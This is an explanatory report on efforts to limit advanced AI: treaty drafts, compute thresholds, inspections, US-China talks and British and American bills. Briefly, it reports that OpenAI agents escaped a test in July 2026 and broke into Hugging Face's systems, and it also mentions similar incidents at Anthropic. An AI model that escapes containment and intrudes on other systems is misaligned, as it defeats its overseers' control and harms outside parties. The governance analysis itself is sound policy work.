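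The treaty lets people keep using existing models on the grounds that, as of August 2025, there was no clear sign these models could do much to help create superintelligence. That reasoning is weaker now that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement. If models on the market can do important AI research, a ban on large training runs isn't enough, and inspectors would also have to check what the models are working on.

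Limiting the use of a trained model would be far harder than limiting training. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. So a limit on training works best if governments impose it before anyone has trained the kind of model they fear.

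### Surprise inspections and research bans

Under the draft treaty, any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could be inspected this way up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each visit unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and each country would still have permanent inspectors at the other's declared sites. Even so, this veto is a large gap in a treaty meant for two countries that don't trust each other.

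Governments and companies have resisted inspectors before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides accepted satellites and other remote checks instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they worried about their trade secrets. AI companies have the same worry, and an inspector could carry their most valuable secrets out on a small storage device, so the draft treaty forbids inspectors to take storage devices out of the building.

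Counting chips also doesn't stop anyone from learning to do more with fewer. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but think the treaty would fail without it.

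To enforce these restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

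A few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. Interviews would also become less useful if AI systems did the research.

### Countries that cheat or stay out

Members of the treaty couldn't sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it. Those countries could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring. Members could also impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, the draft treaty allows sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

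Members would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression if they followed the rules, but that promise wouldn't bind the country under attack. A member could also strike without waiting for the council, which would review the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they think a clear one deters better than a vague one. It would probably deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other.

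A member could also cheat faster than diplomats could respond. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, and in that time 100,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the training compute of GPT-4. The treaty therefore depends on inspectors who are already on site. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft leaves out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

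A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its AI chips first. A country that wanted to race would be unlikely to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to obstruct withdrawal in practice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

### What the IAEA can and cannot teach

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate take the IAEA as their model. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. According to figures that Scher and colleagues collected, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 tamper-evident seals. Under a protocol approved in 1997, inspectors can also look for material that a country has not declared. They have relied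 on tips from governments, including satellite images and documents about Iran's secret enrichment work.

An AI inspectorate could copy a good deal of this. It might even have some advantages, because far fewer places can make advanced chips than can mine uranium, and AI chips last only a few years, so a hidden stock would soon be out of date. Other differences make its job harder:

- Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original where it was.
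- Uranium enriched for a power station needs much more enrichment before it is useful in a bomb. The same AI chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.
- A reactor holds few of its customers' secrets. A large data centre may hold thousands of companies' data as well as the owner's models.
- The world has survived several failures of the nuclear system. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained the bomb, whereas Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

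The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. It doesn't have to lower that figure every year, because the amount needed depends on physics, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its limit.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Any limit on training compute, including Aguirre's cap, would have to fall as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of r each year, a limit that starts at L has to fall to L ÷ rᵗ after t years. If r is 3, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 4 × 10²⁵.

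Nobody knows r very well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) brings together several estimates. One comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, in which the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency improved about 2.7 times a year. Another estimate, 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), comes from the falling price of running models that get the same score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This estimate measures the cost of using a model, not of training one.

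Other estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about six times a year for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a figure of several times a year, possibly ten or more, though changing the statistical assumptions can move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match a score on the Artificial Analysis index. This rate is close to what an enforcer needs to know, but the figure of 60 depends partly on weights the analyst chose by judgement.

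| Efficiency gain per year | A limit of 10²⁷ falls after one year to | After three years to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ |

At the lowest rate, governments could revise the limit every few years. At the highest, 16 H100s could do in less than four days what now takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and no register of data centres would help. Nobody has shown that a rate that high could last for three years. The rates in the middle rows seem more likely, but even with threefold progress a year, Scher and colleagues' cut-off for registering clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three.

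Averages also hide sudden jumps and large differences between developers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The same limit could therefore stop one company while barely affecting another.

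A limit on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly at large scale, so developers who can't train large models would gain less from them and might discover fewer. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow such discoveries. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore be tight enough to have some effect, but one of 10²⁷ FLOP probably wouldn't be.

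Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Letting it work longer on each question adds no training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which Aguirre's accounting rules are meant to catch. Fine-tuning a model for a new purpose usually takes less than 1% of its original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The draft treaty's cap on further training would still let someone fine-tune a model the size of GPT-4 with 0.5% of its original compute.

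The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly, and that the limit change whenever a model reaches a set test score with less compute than any before it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the United States and China would both have to approve the change. If either refused, the old limit would return and allow more capable models every year. A government that regretted signing could therefore weaken the treaty without breaking it, by voting against lower limits.

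### How would the limit end?

People who want to postpone AGI need some way to decide when the wait is over. Finke surveyed treaties on subjects ranging from nuclear arms control to the ozone layer and found none with criteria for when its job was done. Most of them deal instead with a country that wants to leave early.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute limit that they would raise in steps. He grades possible conditions for raising it on four qualities and gives the most weight to the first.

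| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has worked before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

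The last condition comes closest to the purpose of the treaty, but governments would have to define "enough". Finke gives an example of how a test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a condition were based on incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one on purpose.

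He therefore recommends that governments start with the limit and work out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members couldn't agree by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

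This would favour governments that want the limit to end, since they could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The MIRI treaty would favour governments that want to keep the limit, because it has no end date and either the United States or China could veto any loosening. It would be harder to get governments to sign, but also harder for them to abandon. Five years is a long time for a fixed limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could end the period by training a model that would have needed 243 times the permitted compute at the start. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under such a limit, so his treaty would slow development but not stop it.

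Before lifting the restrictions, Scher and colleagues would want a years-long record of solved alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. So in their plan, as in *A Narrow Path*, a joint project could follow the ban. Finke assumes the limit would still apply to everyone outside the project.

Checking whether such a project exists is fairly easy, but its existence doesn't show that AGI is safe to build. The project would still have to decide when to go ahead, though Finke thinks it would do so under much better conditions than competing companies have. He also doubts that many governments would want to create an organisation that might become more powerful than they are. If the treaty required a particular country to join before anyone could raise the limit, that country could keep the limit in place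 by staying out.

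## What have governments agreed to, and what have they refused?

A lasting limit on AGI would need the support of at least the United States and China. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to work on a way to warn each other about serious incidents. None of their announcements included a limit on training or a joint laboratory. Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed banning superintelligence, but neither government supports the proposals.

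### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country notify the other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Leaving these out may have made the talks easier to hold, but most plans for enforcing a compute limit depend on counting chips, so the two governments can't negotiate such a limit without discussing chips.

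On the day he welcomed Xi to the White House, Trump ruled out negotiating limits on AI. He wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi then said in his remarks that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. He didn't ask for a limit, so Trump may have been right about China's position.

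Two days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so the talks aren't specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. Earlier the same week, Bessent had called them the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue".

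Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This could be more useful than the incident channel. If both governments trusted the same tests, they could at least agree on which models were dangerous, which a limit based on capabilities would require. But Bessent was describing his hopes, and he warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

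### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. Beijing had already threatened countermeasures. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The next day, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd,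 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

These statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules made by an international body but would accept a deal with Xi. That position would rule out a UN-run project but could allow a treaty like MIRI's, which the United States and China would lead. But MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would end the training of new flagship models, and AI companies would probably lose the kind of value that Trump wants to protect.

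The Chinese account is more cautious than Trump's. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing's summary of the meeting called for closer coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI, and did not address chip restrictions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI". Trump, by contrast, announced that they had agreed to do so.

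The most specific American claim is about war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Neither Rediff nor The Straits Times mentions such a promise in its summary of the Chinese account. In 2024, by contrast, both governments' official accounts said that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is vaguer, because somebody has to define "major" and decide how much human involvement is enough.

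Both countries could keep this promise and still race to build AGI. Bessent treated the promise and the race as separate subjects. In the same interview, he said that the United States was ahead in the AI race and "must stay ahead", and that its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The status of the incident channel is also unclear. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. After Shenzhen, The Straits Times wrote only that they had agreed in principle to explore it and that its scope and operation remained unclear. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart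 after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

The governments also have to decide what to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Washington might have considered this a domestic matter because both companies are American, but Beijing might have wanted to know about the escape. CICIR, a Chinese think tank on international relations, argues that countries should share terms for describing risks instead of sharing technology. The two governments could use such terms to agree on which incidents to report without showing each other their models. The terms would also be useful in a treaty that limited AI, but a joint laboratory would need much more, because its members would have to share the technology itself.

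Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, WGCU reports. MacAskill's international project would put only half of its computing power in the United States, so American companies could do little to help build it under that policy.

The next meeting between Trump and Xi is due in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. They will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because the two countries still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January. The summit as a whole may not produce much more on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda.

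Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements from earlier meetings into working arrangements. The incident channel is a fairly easy test because it costs little and restricts nobody's AI. If the two governments can't make it work, they are unlikely to manage inspections of each other's data centres.

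### A British bill against superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, drafted the bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a UK ban as the first step towards an international agreement.

According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system that can cause serious damage to Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". In an earlier draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, those authorities are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police.

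This definition needs no compute limit and no measure of intelligence. A system that could only prove theorems would be legal however brilliant it was, while a fairly narrow system that could disable the armed forces might not be. The drawback is that nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower the government. The draft therefore also regulates what it calls precursors to superintelligence:

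- Computing power. Officials could require the main suppliers to record who uses their AI computing power, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Any supplier would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law.
- Dangerous skills. These are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when AI does them without meaningful human control. Developers would have to avoid improving these skills, for example by filtering training data.
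- Automated AI research. This would be a crime even if it never led to superintelligence.

An AI system could still help with research if a person specified or approved its goals, designs and methods before each important stage. A coding assistant would usually be legal, but an agent that spent a week choosing its own experiments would not be. For the dangerous skills, the draft disregards nominal human involvement. The clause on research has no such wording, so a company might try to comply by having someone approve plans they hadn't read.

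Anyone who built superintelligence, or automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The court would normally also order the models involved to be destroyed.

A developer could be guilty of recklessness without intending to build superintelligence. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever a developer's work is connected with a material improvement in one of the dangerous skills. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer had been unreasonable about that risk. Neither an intention to bring benefits nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence to deliberate development.

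These rules could affect AI well short of superintelligence. A model that gets better at programming is likely to get better at finding security flaws, and a security company may train a model to break into systems to test its clients' defences. Judges and ministers would have a lot of influence over how much ordinary AI development remained legal. The draft tells ministers to keep the required precautions proportionate to the risk, but the text Sobel introduced may differ in detail.

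The draft would bind the British government as well as companies. A project like MAGIC could probably do its early work in Britain, but it would need a change in the law before it built anything that met the definition of superintelligence.

Within a week of the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was considering narrower measures against national security risks. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law because they lack government support and get little parliamentary time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment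 Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date of the bill's first main debate and describes the bill as unlikely to get much further.

The bill may be more useful for putting pressure on ministers. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's programme when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He also belongs to a group of over 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules for the most powerful AI, a weaker demand than a ban.

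### Two American proposals

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban AI systems more intelligent than humans. It would also halt all other advanced AI research until new safety rules were in place, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. The pause would at first affect far more companies than the ban. Depending on how the bill defined "advanced", the pause could stop work on new cancer models as well as new chatbots.

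ControlAI advised on that bill and has also given congressional offices its own draft. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says the draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence. He describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human could control. He considers the slowdown that AI companies have asked for useless against the risk of extinction, because it would only delay superintelligence.

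| | Sobel's bill | Sanders and Casar's proposal | ControlAI's American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can overpower the authorities and seriously damage British security | AI more intelligent than humans | In Miotti's description, autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody can control |
| What stays legal | Other AI, with restrictions on precursors | AI that isn't "advanced"; other advanced research could resume under new safety rules | Other AI, including military AI |
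| What happens abroad | Britain must seek a global ban | The United States must seek a global ban | Agreements between countries, backed by deterrence |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Before Parliament, without government support | Announced, but unlikely to pass | Shared with offices in both parties |

None of the three uses a compute limit as its definition, though such limits could help enforce any of them. All three target superintelligence, so a company might be able to legally build AGI that falls short of the relevant definition. The British ban on automated AI research would make that difficult in practice, since AGI could do such research.

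The two American proposals have poor prospects. Mynet points out that Sanders is an independent and Casar a Democrat, while Republicans controlled Congress, and the White House opposed this kind of restriction. Republicans lost ground in the November elections, but the president can still veto a bill, and bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Some Republicans share the concern, though. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

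Miotti's plan for other countries has become less centralised since MAGIC. He now wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop everyone else from building it, starting with agreements between pairs of countries. He rejects a global regulator, and his article doesn't mention a joint laboratory. Washington is probably more likely to accept this plan, but it relies on Western control of advanced chips, which may not last. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to make its own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

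### Steps that leave AGI legal

Legislators are more likely to pass rules about particular dangers. Mynet reports that in July, Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. The British government rejected a similar idea. A kill switch doesn't limit what anyone may build, but both a treaty and a joint project would need a reliable way to stop a system.

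The White House chose a voluntary accord with no legal force. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the document, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. If the auditors get real access, they could learn how to check a frontier developer from the inside, which would help enforce a limit. But the accord sets no limit, and a company can withdraw if a rival pulls ahead, which is when a limit would matter most.

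In a letter in October, about 400 scientists asked for an international body on AI. The body would have only the powers that governments gave it. The US and Chinese governments would have to concede much less to an office that published reports than to an inspectorate that could enter their data centres.

China has been more willing than the United States to propose new institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at an AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships could give poorer countries more access to AI and more influence over its rules, but they don't commit China to slowing its own laboratories. They might also make MacAskill's project harder to set up, because a country that relies on Chinese AI has less reason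 to join a group led by the United States.

The European Union comes closest to a joint laboratory, at least in name. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared the plan to CERN. The data centres would let European companies and researchers train large models and give Europe some experience of sharing expensive AI equipment, but the plan would not stop others from training such models elsewhere.

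### Waiting for a shock

Governments might accept much more after a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience in Westminster that there was a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as coordinated sabotage of financial systems or electricity grids. According to Mynet, he thought such a disaster was the best realistic outcome if AI development continued without regulation.

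Chernobyl is a useful precedent for what governments do next about AI. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a convention that required them to notify each other of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects. They could agree quickly because notification required little of them. The convention didn't limit the number of reactors or create an international body to run them. The United States and China have started with notification before any comparable AI disaster, so a disaster might push them further, but it might also just lead them to finish the channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

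The events of 2026 give a little evidence about smaller shocks. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic helped put superintelligence before Parliament but didn't persuade the British government to support a ban. Trump announced the joint guardrails as technology outages were increasing in the United States. The outages had already led him to replace his cyber director, but WGCU mentions them as background to the announcement, not as its cause.

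Forethought has proposed a way to act before a disaster happens. Governments would agree in advance which AI capabilities would trigger an international convention. Governments that doubt AGI is close could agree to this easily, because they wouldn't expect the convention to happen. If they turned out to be wrong, they would already have promised to negotiate.

Someone would have to decide when AI had crossed the threshold. If that depended on companies' own ratings, each company would have a reason to rate its models low, and Anthropic had the same incentive under its old policy. A threshold based on AI research might already have been crossed, given OpenAI's "high" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent testers would be more trustworthy if they could examine models before release.

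The convention would also have to work quickly. The conference that founded the United Nations in 1945 took two months, working from a draft that diplomats had prepared the year before. If AI training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 20% in two months. In Forethought's extreme scenario, a 100,000-fold gain within a year, they would improve nearly sevenfold in the same time. The systems under negotiation could then be out of date before the delegates finished.

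Developers would therefore probably have to pause while the convention met, and governments would need to agree on that pause beforehand. Before anyone reached the threshold, governments could also draft treaty texts, as MIRI has done, and prepare shared tests. The tests could come out of the exchange that Bessent described, if the two governments go through with it.
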